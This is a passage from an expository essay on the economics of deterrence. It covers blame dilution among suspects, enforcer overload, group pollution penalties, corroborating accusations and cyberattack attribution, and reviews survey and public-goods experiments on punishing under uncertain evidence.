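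If the authority reduces the penalty for the moderate crime to 0.6, switching to it brings an expected gain of 0.065, and one of the two offenders switches. The second offender now has a 65% chance of being investigated and would expect to lose by committing the severe crime. The moderate crime would not be worthwhile either, because the two would then be equally likely to be investigated, so the second offender stops. The first then has a 65% chance of being investigated and stops too. The lighter penalty has ended the wave of severe crime, and no one is left committing the moderate crime.

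Where crime is already low, the lighter penalty often does harm because it makes moderate crime more attractive to people who would otherwise obey the law. Bond and Hagerty also show that adding investigators in such places can increase severe crime, while better information about whom to investigate reduces crime.

Potential offenders seldom know their true chance of punishment. In Sah's model (*Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime*, 1991), they estimate it from the information available to them. According to Sah's 1990 working paper of the same name, this information comes largely from their own experience and that of their acquaintances. Someone who knows ten offenders, two of whom went to prison, might put the risk at 20%, while someone in a quieter neighbourhood who knows four, two of whom went to prison, might put it at 50%. Past crime rates thus influence present ones, and two groups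 in similar economic circumstances can have different crime rates.

People seem to learn from enforcement around them. Rincke and Traxler (2009), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied whether households paid their television licence fees, using snowfall to isolate changes in local inspections that were unrelated to households' willingness to pay. On average, every three detections led one additional household to comply, and compliance rose markedly among households that inspectors had not visited. This supports Sah's assumption about how people form their estimates, but it is weaker evidence for overload because the inspections varied with the weather, not with the number of households evading the fee.

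### Two stable outcomes or one

To compare overload with blame dilution, suppose the ten firms' regulator has unlimited staff but poor evidence. The traces of each violation point to the right firm 70% of the time and are otherwise equally likely to point to any of the other nine. As with the four suspects, when the traces point to a firm, suspicion of that firm is 70% whether each firm violates in one year out of ten or in every year. A regulator with perfect evidence but only two investigations a year would penalise a violator about 92% of the time if each firm violated in one year out of ten, but only 20% if all violated every year.

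Overload thus depends on the number of violations relative to the enforcer's capacity. Suspicion depends mainly on relative rates, which is why the cyberattack model has only one equilibrium. Any six other violators are enough to make a firm want to join them under overload, whereas under dilution a firm gains cover only from violators whose traces could be mistaken for its own.

Universal compliance also cannot sustain itself under dilution if false alarms are possible. A regulator that expected every firm to comply would dismiss any evidence as a false alarm and punish nobody, so the firms would start to violate. Under overload, by contrast, a lone violator has the regulator's full attention, and its guilt is not in doubt.

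Beliefs about guilt can still produce more than one equilibrium in other settings. Rasmusen's paper is mainly about stigma, in this case the lower wages that employers pay people with criminal records. Employers see who has a conviction but not who has committed a crime. Suppose that a share k of workers commit crimes, that courts convict a share q of those offenders, and that criminals produce y less than other workers. A conviction then lowers a worker's wage by

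y × (1 − k) / (1 − qk).

If courts convict half of all offenders and 10% of workers commit crimes, a conviction costs a worker about 95% of y. If 80% of workers commit crimes, it costs only 33% of y, because many workers with clean records are also criminals and employers therefore pay everyone with a clean record less. Crime becomes more attractive as it becomes more common, so a society can settle at either a low or a high crime rate.

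The cyberattack model rules this out by assuming that the punisher never acts when it sees nothing unusual. Employers in Rasmusen's model in effect act without evidence when they reduce the wages of all workers without convictions because some of them are probably criminals.

### Which outcome prevails

When two outcomes are possible, deterrence depends partly on which one people expect. *Multiple Equilibria and Equilibrium Selection in the Crime Commission Game* (Baker and Miceli, 2024) examines several criteria that game theorists use to choose between equilibria when crime may overwhelm the enforcers.

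The payoff dominance criterion selects the outcome that the players prefer. Each of the ten firms expects to gain 0.1 if all violate and nothing if all comply, so this criterion selects the crime wave. Another criterion, risk dominance, favours the choice that is safer for a player unsure what the others will do. The global games approach gives each player slightly different information about the payoffs. In a game like this one, each firm then acts as if every number of other violators, from none to nine, were equally likely. The chance of paying the penalty averages about 49% over those ten cases, so the expected penalty exceeds the gain of 0.3 and the firms comply.

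Payoff dominance is more plausible if the firms can talk to one another and agree to violate together. Firms that have to guess what the others will do have more reason to be cautious. Under the global games approach, they would choose the crime wave only if violating were worth more than about 0.49.

Visible disorder may influence these guesses. According to the broken-windows theory, minor disorder such as graffiti encourages more serious crime. Berg and Kim (2019), in *Economics of the Broken Window Theory*, explain this by arguing that the chance of arrest depends on the crime rate, so expectations about crime can be self-fulfilling. *The broken-windows theory of crime* (Miceli and Segerson, 2024), which cites *Preventing Crime Waves*, gives the theory a Bayesian treatment. A potential offender who reasons this way could treat a broken window as evidence of how much crime there is, and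 therefore of how stretched the police are. Crime would then spread because of what offenders believe about enforcement, whereas in blame dilution it spreads because of what the punisher believes about guilt.

It is hard to tell from crime statistics whether overloaded enforcement contributes to crime. *Crime and Social Interactions* (1996) uses the large differences in crime rates between cities to estimate how much people's decisions influence one another. The estimated influence is strongest for petty crimes such as larceny and car theft, moderate for assault, burglary and robbery, and almost negligible for murder and rape. Overload could explain this pattern if stretched police forces drop petty cases first. But the same method finds substantial influence on decisions about schooling, which don't involve police, so imitation could explain the pattern just as well.

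Rasmusen offers evidence against overload as an explanation for the long rise in American crime. From 1960 to 1980, the number of prison inmates per crime fell by 58% and crime per young person rose by 51%, which fits the overload theory. By 1990, the number of inmates per crime was nearly back at its 1960 level, yet crime per young person was 166% higher. If overload worked only by reducing the expected penalty, restoring the penalty should have brought crime down. Rasmusen suggests that social influences such as stigma may matter more over several decades.

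### Concentrating on a few offenders at a time

An overloaded regulator could hire more investigators. In the ten-firm example, four investigations a year would raise each firm's risk to at least 40%, too high for violating to be worthwhile. Once all the firms complied, the regulator could go back to two investigations a year without setting off another wave.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug and crime policy, explains how an enforcer can get compliance with fewer punishments by announcing whom it will punish first. In his example, Al and Bob must each spend $10 to comply with a rule or risk a $15 penalty. The enforcer knows who has violated but can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to lose $7.50, which is cheaper than complying. But if the enforcer announces that it will punish Al whenever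 both violate, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to face the penalty, so he complies too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

The ten firms' regulator can do the same by numbering them and announcing that it will always investigate the two lowest-numbered violators. Firms 1 and 2 would certainly be penalized for a violation, so they comply. Firms 3 and 4 are then next in line, so they comply too, and so on down the list. If the firms don't think that far ahead, the regulator can get them to comply two at a time. Once four have complied, the remaining six each face a one-in-three chance of investigation even if the regulator chooses among them at random, which is enough to make them stop. The first four must still expect to be investigated first if they violate again.

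Kleiman calls this "dynamic concentration". He and Beau Kilmer analysed it in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009). According to the abstract, reproduced by Computational Legal Studies, concentrating sanctions can reduce the punishment needed to move from high to low violation rates, especially if warnings come first. Kleiman cites as examples HOPE, a probation programme in Hawaii, and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point, North Carolina. In both, officials could direct their threats at known individuals. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime*, a systematic review of such programmes, also identifies direct and explicit warnings as a key element.

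The method is less effective when the regulator doesn't know which firms violated. If it can find out only by investigating, it has to keep investigating firms 1 and 2 to keep them compliant, and the other eight can violate freely. It would do better to spread its two investigations at random over six firms. Each of the six would then face a one-in-three risk of investigation, just enough to outweigh the gain of 0.3 from violating. The other four would still violate. No tipping point would help the regulator, because one firm's compliance would not free any staff to investigate another.

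Suppose the regulator knows that a violation has occurred, but even after an investigation the evidence points to the right firm only 70% of the time, as before. All ten firms are violating, and the regulator, which acts only when its suspicion of a firm exceeds two thirds, threatens to act first on evidence against firm 1. If firm 1 complies, any later evidence against it must come from another firm's violation, so the regulator has no reason to act on that evidence. The threat can reduce firm 1's violations only to about 86% of the others' rate, because below that, suspicion of firm 1 would fall under two thirds and the regulator would not act.

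The regulator could overcome this by binding itself to punish the firms at the top of the list whenever the evidence pointed to them. Suppose each firm can pay at most one penalty a year. While the other nine firms were violating, firm 1 would pay the penalty in 78% of years if it violated and 26% if it complied. That difference is large enough to make it comply, and the other firms would follow in turn. False accusations would become rarer as more firms complied, and would stop once they all did. But until then, the regulator would be punishing firms it knew had obeyed the rule. If it were unwilling to do that, it would need better evidence or a rule that does not depend on finding the culprit, such as one based on the total pollution in the river.

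## When one violation restrains the others

A regulator that cannot tell which firms are polluting a river can still measure the pollution in the river. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson (1985; journal version 1988) proposed charging every suspected polluter according to that measurement. Nonpoint pollution has no single outlet to monitor. Her main example is farm runoff. The authorities can often name the likely polluters but cannot work out how much damage each one caused, because the weather affects the result and inspecting every farm would cost too much.

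Let Q be the measured pollution and L the limit. Under Segerson's scheme, each polluter i pays

tᵢ × (Q − L) when Q is at or below L,

tᵢ × (Q − L) + kᵢ when Q is above L.

The first part is a tax on pollution above the limit, which becomes a subsidy when pollution is below it. The second part, kᵢ, is a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit by any amount. The regulator can use either part alone or both.

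Segerson's tax removes the incentive to free-ride by charging each polluter for the full damage. If a unit of pollution does $100 of damage and ten farms share the cost equally, a farm that adds a unit pays only $10 for it. Under Segerson's tax, each of the ten would pay $100. The regulator then collects more than the damage is worth. When pollution is low, it may also pay far more in subsidies than the cleaner water is worth, because it credits every farm with the whole improvement. A pure penalty avoids those subsidies but cannot reward a farm that does more than its share.

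Under the scheme's tax, an extra unit of pollution costs a farm tᵢ whatever the others do, so violations are neither complements nor substitutes. The fixed penalty makes the cost of an extra unit depend on how close the others have already brought the river to the limit.

### Below the limit and above it

Suppose every firm pays a penalty D if measured pollution exceeds L. Measured pollution is the firms' combined pollution T plus random noise, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chance of a penalty is Φ((T − L)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The expected cost of polluting slightly more, per unit, is D times the rate at which this chance grows:

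(D/σ) × φ(z), with z = (T − L)/σ,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. When other firms pollute more, this cost changes at the rate

−(D/σ²) × z × φ(z).

Below the limit z is negative, so the expression is positive. Pollution by others makes each firm's next unit more expensive, and violations are strategic substitutes. Above the limit the sign flips and they are complements. With a limit of 100, a standard deviation of 10 and a penalty of 1,000, the figures are:

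| Combined pollution | Chance of a penalty | Expected cost per extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2% | 5 |
| 90 | 16% | 24 |
| 100 | 50% | 40 |
| 110 | 84% | 24 |
| 120 | 98% | 5 |

At 120 every firm is almost certain to pay, but almost nothing it does will change that.

In one example, a firm gains 20 from each unit it emits and can emit at most 40. If the others emit 70 in total, it emits about 18, which brings the total to 88, where another unit would cost the firm as much as it gains. If the others emit 80, it cuts back to about 8. But if they emit 95, it emits all 40, because even emitting nothing would leave it with a 31% chance of the penalty. It prefers to earn the 800 and almost certainly pay the penalty. The firm switches when the others emit about 92, somewhat below the limit, because it compares emitting nothing with emitting all 40.

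Segerson sets each firm's fixed penalty, kᵢ, so that the firm abates the right amount if the others abate as planned. This is a weakness, because the same penalty may no longer restrain anyone when the others fall well short of the plan.

Three firms are enough to show both effects. Let each gain 0.3 by violating, and let all three pay a penalty of 1 as soon as at least two have violated. Firm A's choice then depends on how many of the others violate:

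| Other firms violating | A's payoff if it complies | A's payoff if it violates | A's gain from violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.7 | +0.3 |

If one other firm violates, A has a reason to hold back, because its own violation would trigger the penalty. That reason disappears if both other firms violate, since A then pays the penalty whether or not it violates. In a stable outcome, either one firm violates and the other two hold back, or all three violate. If A expects each of the others to violate independently with probability p, its own violation triggers the penalty with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 50% and 18% when p is 10% or 90%.

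The regulator never has to decide who is guilty, so doubt about which firm violated protects none of them. But a compliant firm has to pay whenever both of the others violate. Segerson's farms face the same risk from the weather, and she notes that a polluter that does nothing to reduce its runoff may also escape payment through luck.

Karp's analysis of the tax version assumes that each firm recognises that it affects the total. A farm that sees itself as one among thousands has little reason to respond to either kind of charge. Firms that cooperate, by contrast, respond too strongly. If ten firms act as one, they count all ten tax bills when deciding whether to emit another unit, so a rate that suits independent firms is ten times too high for them. In *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, Millock and Salanié find that this severely constrains a regulator who does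 not know how far the polluters cooperate. If the regulator can pay to monitor emissions, they propose offering cooperative groups a low tax on the total and taxing the members of other groups individually.

A charge on the total can also serve as a threat. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) considers a scheme in which polluters restrain themselves voluntarily, but all pay a tax if the group misses its target.

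### Accusations that corroborate one another

Evidence about one offence can also make another riskier to commit. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies a manager who can abuse several subordinates. The cyberattack model, by contrast, has several suspects and at most one attack at a time.

In their model, each subordinate knows only whether the manager abused him or her. Some abused subordinates stay silent because the manager will retaliate if an accusation fails, and some who were not abused accuse the manager because of a grudge. A judge sees the accusations and convicts if the probability that the manager committed at least one offence exceeds a threshold. The manager gains 1 from each offence and loses a fixed amount if convicted.

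Let q(1, 1) be the chance of conviction when both of two subordinates accuse the manager, q(1, 0) and q(0, 1) the chance when only one does, and q(0, 0) the chance when neither does. The manager's offences are substitutes if

q(1, 1) + q(0, 0) − q(1, 0) − q(0, 1)

is positive and complements if it is negative. A positive value means that the second accusation adds more to the chance of conviction than the first.

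As a hypothetical example, suppose a victim makes an accusation half the time, a subordinate who has not been abused does so 10% of the time, and the two decide independently.

| Offences | Chance of conviction if the judge needs two accusations | Chance of conviction if one accusation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 1 | 5% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 75% |

When the judge needs two accusations to convict, the first offence raises the manager's risk of conviction by 4 percentage points. The second raises it by another 20, because the first victim may support the second victim's accusation. If the manager loses 10 when convicted, the expected loss is 0.4 from the first offence, which is worth committing, and 2 from the second, which is not.

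When one accusation is enough to convict, the first offence raises a manager's chance of conviction by 36 percentage points and the second by only 20 more. If each offence gains the manager 1 and conviction carries a penalty of 3, a single offence adds 1.08 to the expected penalty and is not worthwhile. Two offences add 1.68 but gain 2, so a manager who commits one has reason to commit the other.

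The judge's standard of proof is fixed in the model, but the number of accusations needed to meet it depends on how people behave. Pei and Strulovici prove that when the punishment is large enough, the judge convicts only if both subordinates accuse the manager, and the manager abuses at most one of them. In that case, a single accusation cannot lead to conviction. If it could, each offence would add appreciably to the manager's risk, and a large enough punishment would stop him from offending at all. But a judge who knew that he never offended would dismiss every accusation as false and never convict, and the manager would then offend freely.

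This restraint weakens the evidence. A victim can infer that the manager has probably spared the other subordinate, who is therefore unlikely to make an accusation, and this discourages the victim from speaking up. A subordinate who has not been abused thinks it more likely that the other one has, and so is more tempted to make a false accusation. As the punishment grows relative to the gain from an offence, accusations become almost worthless as evidence, and the probability that the manager commits an offence approaches the judge's threshold for conviction. With only one potential witness, a very large punishment brings the probability of an offence close to zero.

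A smaller punishment can therefore reduce the chance of any abuse, although a manager who does offend then abuses both subordinates. Another remedy is to judge each accusation separately. Pei and Strulovici describe an equilibrium in which each accusation raises the chance of conviction by the same amount. One offence then has no effect on the risk from the next, and the accusations become credible again. Judges might find this rule hard to follow because, with a 50% threshold, it would acquit a defendant with a 49% chance of having abused each of two people, even when the chance that he abused at least one of them is 98%.

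Pei and Strulovici (2021), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, describe the cost of convicting on the probability of at least one crime: it lowers the largest number of crimes anyone commits but raises the expected frequency of crime. The same sign condition appears in the appendix to Pei and Strulovici (2024), *When to Convict Defendants Facing Multiple Accusations?*

Part of this reasoning applies to several offenders. Suppose two managers each have one subordinate, and the company dismisses both managers if both subordinates complain. With the same reporting rates, abuse by the first manager raises that manager's risk of dismissal by 4 percentage points if the second behaves well and by 20 if the second is abusive. If dismissal means a loss of 10, exactly one manager is abusive in each stable outcome, as in the hawk-dove game.

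The witnesses' credibility collapses because one person decides about both victims and deliberately spares one. This doesn't necessarily happen when two managers choose independently, because their choices create no such pattern and a victim learns nothing about what happened to the other subordinate. A single offender also bears all the risk that the second offence adds to the first, whereas each of the two managers ignores the risk that his conduct creates for the other.

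More importantly, the company must treat a complaint about one manager as evidence against both. This could be reasonable if it suspects a shared practice or a joint decision. But if there was a single offence and the company is trying to find out who committed it, evidence against one suspect helps to clear the other, which leads to blame dilution again.

### Rules fixed before the violation

In the basic cyberattack model, the punisher looks at the evidence and chooses the best response at that moment. A government can sometimes commit to a response beforehand, for example by publishing a military doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it, or by authorising them to respond without asking permission. Baliga and colleagues work out the best rule for a punisher who can commit in this way.

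If the punisher's rule never changes, one attacker's behavior doesn't affect the others'. Attacker i's cutoff depends on its chance of punishment after each kind of evidence, and a permanent rule fixes those chances whatever the other attackers do. The case is harder when the punisher keeps its word but chooses a new rule after learning that one attacker has become more aggressive.

Without commitment, the punisher's threshold for acting against i is 1 − βᵢ(e), the probability that i is innocent. With commitment, the best threshold is

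Yᵢ(e) = 1 − βᵢ(e) − γ × fᵢ(Xᵢ) × (πᵢ(e) − π₀(e)) × lᵢ / N(e).

The new term measures the value of deterring i. The factor γ is the probability that somebody has an opportunity to attack, and fᵢ(Xᵢ) measures how many of i's possible benefits lie close to its cutoff, where a slightly higher risk would deter it. πᵢ(e) − π₀(e) is how much more likely the evidence is after an attack by i than after no attack. lᵢ is the punisher's total loss from an attack by i, which includes the direct damage and the losses from any mistaken punishments that follow, minus the gains from any correct ones. N(e) is the denominator in the earlier formula for suspicion and grows with the overall frequency of evidence e.

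When attacker j becomes more aggressive, suspicion of i falls, which raises the threshold and protects i, as before. But lᵢ typically rises, because the punisher is now more inclined to blame j. If i attacks, the punisher is more likely to punish j wrongly and less likely to punish i. This makes an attack by i worse for the punisher, who therefore has a reason to lower the threshold to deter i.

The change in lᵢ can be substantial. In the earlier example with two attackers and evidence that is right 70% of the time, suppose the direct damage from an attack is 1. If both attack equally often and the punisher responds as it would without commitment, an attack by i causes the punisher an overall loss of 0.71. If j attacks three times as often as i, the loss rises to 0.95. Almost all of the increase comes from punishing the wrong attacker or failing to punish the right one.

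Baliga and colleagues therefore say that complementarity "partially breaks down". Greater aggression by one attacker can now make another attack less, but they do not claim that it always does. When j attacks more, N(e) also grows. This reduces the weight of the new term, because a threat to punish i after this evidence now leads to more mistakes for each attack it prevents. The net effect depends on the attackers' motives and the evidence.

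Commitment makes every attacker attack less often, or at worst equally often. But the best rule can respond less often to some kinds of evidence than the punisher would without commitment. In the paper's example with one attacker, two signals can raise suspicion, but the weaker one is equally likely with or without an attack. Without commitment, the punisher responds to either signal half the time. With commitment, it responds to the stronger signal three quarters of the time and ignores the weaker one. The share of periods with an attack then falls from a half to a quarter.

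The new term also determines which attackers should face the strongest threats. These are the attackers that threats are most likely to sway and whose attacks are easiest to recognise, even if others are more aggressive. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticise the 2018 American cyber strategy, which focused on Russia and China. If an attacker would strike under almost any threat, its benefit from attacking is rarely close to the cutoff above which it strikes, so a more severe threat prevents few attacks.

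### Greater vigilance after a discovery

None of these papers considers a punisher that watches everyone more closely after discovering one violation, but an example suggests how this could restrain the others. Suppose a violation is worth 0.3 to the violator and the penalty is 1. The punisher normally detects 20% of violations, but detects 50% after discovering one, and it always identifies the culprit. A's expected penalty is normally 0.2, so A would violate. After the punisher discovers a violation by B, A's expected penalty rises to 0.5, so A would not.

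If A cannot tell whether the punisher has discovered any of B's violations, the effect on A depends on how often B violates. After one violation by B, A's risk of detection is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%, and violating is still worthwhile for A. After three, the punisher has about a 49% chance of having discovered at least one, and A's risk rises to about 35%, which is enough to deter A.

When evidence is ambiguous, greater vigilance raises the other suspects' risk of punishment, while blame dilution lowers it. In the example with four suspects, B's threefold increase in violations reduced A's risk of punishment for a violation from 52% to 43%, assuming the punisher noticed every violation. If the punisher noticed only half of everyone's violations, A's risk would start at 26%. After B's increase, the punisher would need to notice about 61% of violations to return A's risk to 26%, and noticing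 more than that would put A at greater risk than before.

B's violation restrains A only if the punisher's extra attention reaches A. If the punisher has a fixed staff and assigns them all to B, A faces less scrutiny than before, as it would under overload. Vigilance that deters later violations could also bring some forward, because if A expects B's violation to come to light soon, it may hurry to commit its own while the punisher is still inattentive.

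### What decides the sign

If B's violation does not change what A gains from its own, the test for complements and substitutes comes down to A's risk of punishment. Let R(a, b) be that risk, where a and b equal 1 if A and B violate and 0 if they comply. Violations are substitutes for A when

R(1, 1) − R(0, 1) > R(1, 0) − R(0, 0),

and complements when the inequality points the other way. The left side is the risk that A adds by violating when B has violated too. A high risk of punishment is not enough to restrain A. When two of the three firms have already violated, the third is certain to pay, but it has no reason to comply because the difference is zero.

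When B's guilt serves as evidence about A, B's violation restrains A if the punisher takes it as a reason to believe A is guilty too, rather than a reason to doubt it. With two suspects for one intrusion, evidence against one is a reason to doubt the other's guilt, whereas complaints about two managers can support each other if the company suspects a shared practice. When a punishment covers everyone, B's violation restrains A if A's violation could still trigger the punishment, but not if others have already triggered it. The discovery of a violation restrains the other actors only if it brings more scrutiny to them. If the punisher revises its rule in advance, B's violation restrains A when the greater need to deter A outweighs the lower suspicion of A.

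The effect of one violation on the others can also reverse as violations accumulate. Firms that hold back because a rival has brought the river close to the pollution limit may all start polluting once someone pushes it well past that limit, even if the penalty and the way pollution is measured stay the same.

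## What cyber incidents and laboratory experiments show

Blame dilution spreads violations only if punishers hold back when another suspect seems more likely to be guilty, and suspects in turn violate more. Known cyberattacks give some idea of what attackers hope to gain from a rival's bad reputation, but rarely show what the attackers would have done without it. Experiments can vary one thing at a time, but so far they have mostly tested these two steps separately.

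### Attacks disguised as someone else's

According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, carried out a cyberattack during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang and routed it through North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a natural suspect because it had already hacked Sony Pictures. The US National Security Agency reports that Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues conclude that North Korea's and Iran's heavy cyber activity made attacking less risky for Russia and helped make Russia more aggressive.

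The disguises are good evidence that Russia wanted others to take the blame. The choice of North Korea and Iran also fits the model's prediction that an impostor prefers to imitate aggressive attackers. But neither case shows that Russia attacked more often because it could shift the blame. If the GRU would have attacked the ceremony anyway, North Korea's record affected only which addresses the GRU used. Showing that Russia attacked more often would require evidence that the GRU would have called off this attack, or others, had North Korea been less active.

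Disguise also differs from the basic mechanism. In the cyberattack model, an aggressive rival protects the other attackers from blame even if they leave only their own traces. Using another country's internet address creates false evidence, which could shift blame onto a country that had never hacked anyone. When Russian agencies broke into the Democratic National Committee's servers before the 2016 election, they posed as Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. The disguise worked at first, and it did not depend on any other state's record of hacking.

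Solar Sunrise, the 1998 investigation that wrongly blamed Iraq, shows that a punisher can act on a mistaken attribution. The United States was then preparing for possible military action against Iraq over weapons inspections, which probably made an Iraqi attack easier to believe. The case would be evidence of contagion only if the teenagers behind the intrusions had counted on Iraq taking the blame, and Baliga and colleagues don't claim that they did.

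### How certain people want to be before retaliating

It is hard to tell from an incident why a government didn't punish a suspected attacker. The United States may have left the Titan Rain intrusions unpunished because it doubted who was responsible, or because it wanted to avoid a conflict with China even if China was responsible. Survey experiments can separate these reasons by varying how certain the attribution is.

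Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between hypothetical responses to cyberattacks. In a typical question, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China attacked the United States in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom did in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, and the researchers estimated that public support required about 60% certainty.

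If the public weighs mistakes as the punisher does in the formula for suspicion, a threshold of 60% means that the public considers hitting the wrong country one and a half times as bad as hitting the right one is good. Blame dilution could then matter in practice, because in the example with four suspects, suspicion of A fell from 70% to 58%, below this threshold, when B tripled its violations.

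Respondents were also more inclined to retaliate against China than against Britain when certainty was 50% in both cases. This could be reasonable, since a mistaken attack on an ally may do more harm. But respondents may also have added their own distrust of China to the 50% estimate, which in practice would already reflect China's record. Counting a country's reputation twice would protect less notorious suspects even more.

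In *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter also asked people to choose between responses. Uncertainty about the attacker reduced support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, which the researchers see as bad for deterrence but good for preventing escalation.

Respondents in *Cyberattacks and public opinion* read how certain the government was about who was responsible, so they did not have to work out how one country's record should affect suspicion of another. The survey supports the idea that lower suspicion leads to less punishment, but it does not show whether people suspect one country less when another becomes more aggressive.

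Some evidence on how blame moves between actors comes from attacks through proxies, such as state-sponsored militias. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) cites experiments by Scott Williamson in which people blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy, but supported forceful retaliation against the proxy as much as against the state. It also cites a study by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, which found Americans more willing to retaliate for a cyberattack by a state or terrorist organisation than for one by unaffiliated individuals. A lone-hacker persona like Guccifer 2.0 would therefore be a useful disguise for a state.

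Sukin and Hedgecock's experiments on cadets at the US Military Academy suggest that hiding responsibility can work against an attacker. The cadets were more likely to favour escalation after cyberattacks and proxy attacks, which the attacker could deny, although they chose milder forms of it. One possible reason is that a target expects a merely proportionate response to invite more such attacks.

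Deniability differs from uncertainty, however, because a punisher who knows who was responsible has no reason to suspect anyone else, even if that actor denies it. Iran, for example, denied involvement in the 2019 attacks on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence. In an earlier survey experiment by the same researchers, *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), the certainty and timing of attribution affected support for retaliation more than the type of attack or the damage did.

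### Punishing on unreliable records

Survey respondents lose nothing if they punish the wrong party, but players in public-goods experiments pay to punish one another and can lose money through other people's mistakes. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. A contribution benefits the group by more than it costs, but the contributor gets back less than they put in, so keeping the money corresponds to a violation.

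Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010), put 192 people, mostly students in Bonn, into groups of four for ten rounds. Players received 20 units per round, and each unit they contributed to the group earned every member 0.4 units. Players then saw a figure for each other member's contribution. The figure was correct 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the condition, and otherwise random. In most groups, players could then spend up to 10 units on punishment, and each unit spent took three from its target.

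The researchers expected players to punish less when the figures were unreliable. They quote the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which as a rule for punishment would require suspicion of about 91%. The players did the opposite:

| Accuracy of the figures | How often players used a chance to punish | Average units spent when they did | Average contribution, out of 20 |
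|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 17.5% | 2.07 | 16.4 |
| 50% | 25.2% | 1.84 | 11.3 |

With only 12 groups in each condition, the punishment results at 90% accuracy are not statistically distinguishable from those at the other accuracy levels. As accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, punishment clearly becomes more frequent and contributions clearly fall, but the drop in the severity of punishment is less certain.

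Even the least reliable figures were somewhat informative. A player who gave nothing appeared as a zero half the time, compared with once in 40 times for a player who gave everything, so punishing someone over a zero could be sensible. But players with unreliable figures also punished small shortfalls more than players with more reliable figures did, and their punishments rose only about a third as steeply with the apparent shortfall. This weakens deterrence even though there is more punishment overall, because free-riding adds less to the punishment a player can expect.

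Punishing people based on half-accurate figures also left the groups poorer. Members earned an average of 31.2 units per round, compared with 36.7 when the figures were accurate. Members of groups with half-accurate figures and no power to punish earned about 35, although they contributed only 8.8 units each.

In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011), 339 students in Sydney played 50 rounds in groups of three, contributing either all or none of their 20 tokens each round. In half the conditions, the public record wrongly showed 10% of contributions as failures to contribute, but never the reverse. Each token spent on regular punishment took three from its target, up to a limit, and each token spent on strong punishment took six, without a limit.

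| Punishment available | Public records | Average contribution | Average punishment points | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accurate | 5.59 | – | 22.80 |
| None | 10% error | 4.04 | – | 22.02 |
| Regular | accurate | 12.40 | 0.64 | 23.66 |
| Regular | 10% error | 9.60 | 1.45 | 19.10 |
| Strong | accurate | 17.61 | 0.48 | 25.45 |
| Strong | 10% error | 16.04 | 0.65 | 23.48 |

Errors more than doubled the use of regular punishment and reduced earnings by about a fifth. With strong punishment, people contributed far more despite the errors, but the harm from punishing cancelled out most of the benefit.

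The averages also suggest, though only roughly, that players did not hold back when they had reason to doubt a record. With regular punishment and errors, players contributed 48% of the time, so about 92% of the records of non-contribution were correct. With strong punishment, they contributed 80% of the time, and only about 71% of such records were correct. In the strong condition, they spent an average of 1.67 points on punishing a player recorded as not contributing, almost the same as the 1.68 they spent when records were always accurate.

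In these games, one player's free-riding does not clear anyone else, because each record concerns one named player's contribution and everyone may be guilty at once. If others free-ride more, a bad record against A becomes more credible, as accusations did in the earlier example with false alarms. The experiments do show that people often punish despite doubts that would make a punisher in the cyberattack model hold back.

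The results may depend on who punishes. Any player in these games could punish any other, perhaps out of anger, whereas the models have one punisher who gains only by punishing the guilty. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, found that letting only one player punish eliminated perverse punishment but did not increase cooperation. By contrast, Ambrus and Greiner (2019), in *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, found that deciding punishment by majority vote increased cooperation and earnings, even when players could not observe contributions perfectly. A government that must persuade a cabinet or its allies before retaliating may therefore be more careful than an individual player.

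*The cost of noise* (2021), a newer experiment, made the punishment itself unreliable. It recruited 384 participants online, in 96 groups, and found that players contributed less and punished more as this noise increased. Groups gained 45% less than they did without noise.

### How potential violators respond

In *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, Baumann and Friehe (2015) studied a game in which one player could take money from another and a third decided, on uncertain evidence, whether to punish. The quality of the evidence affected the punishers' decisions, but the size of the penalty and the harm done did not. Potential violators responded strongly to how likely they thought punishment was and hardly at all to how severe it would be.

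This is encouraging for the theory, because a rival's bad reputation would make no difference to people who ignored the probability of punishment. But the probability in this game did not depend on what another suspect had done. In real cases, a suspect would have to notice that a rival had become more aggressive, realise that the punisher had noticed too, and work out how this affected its own risk of punishment.

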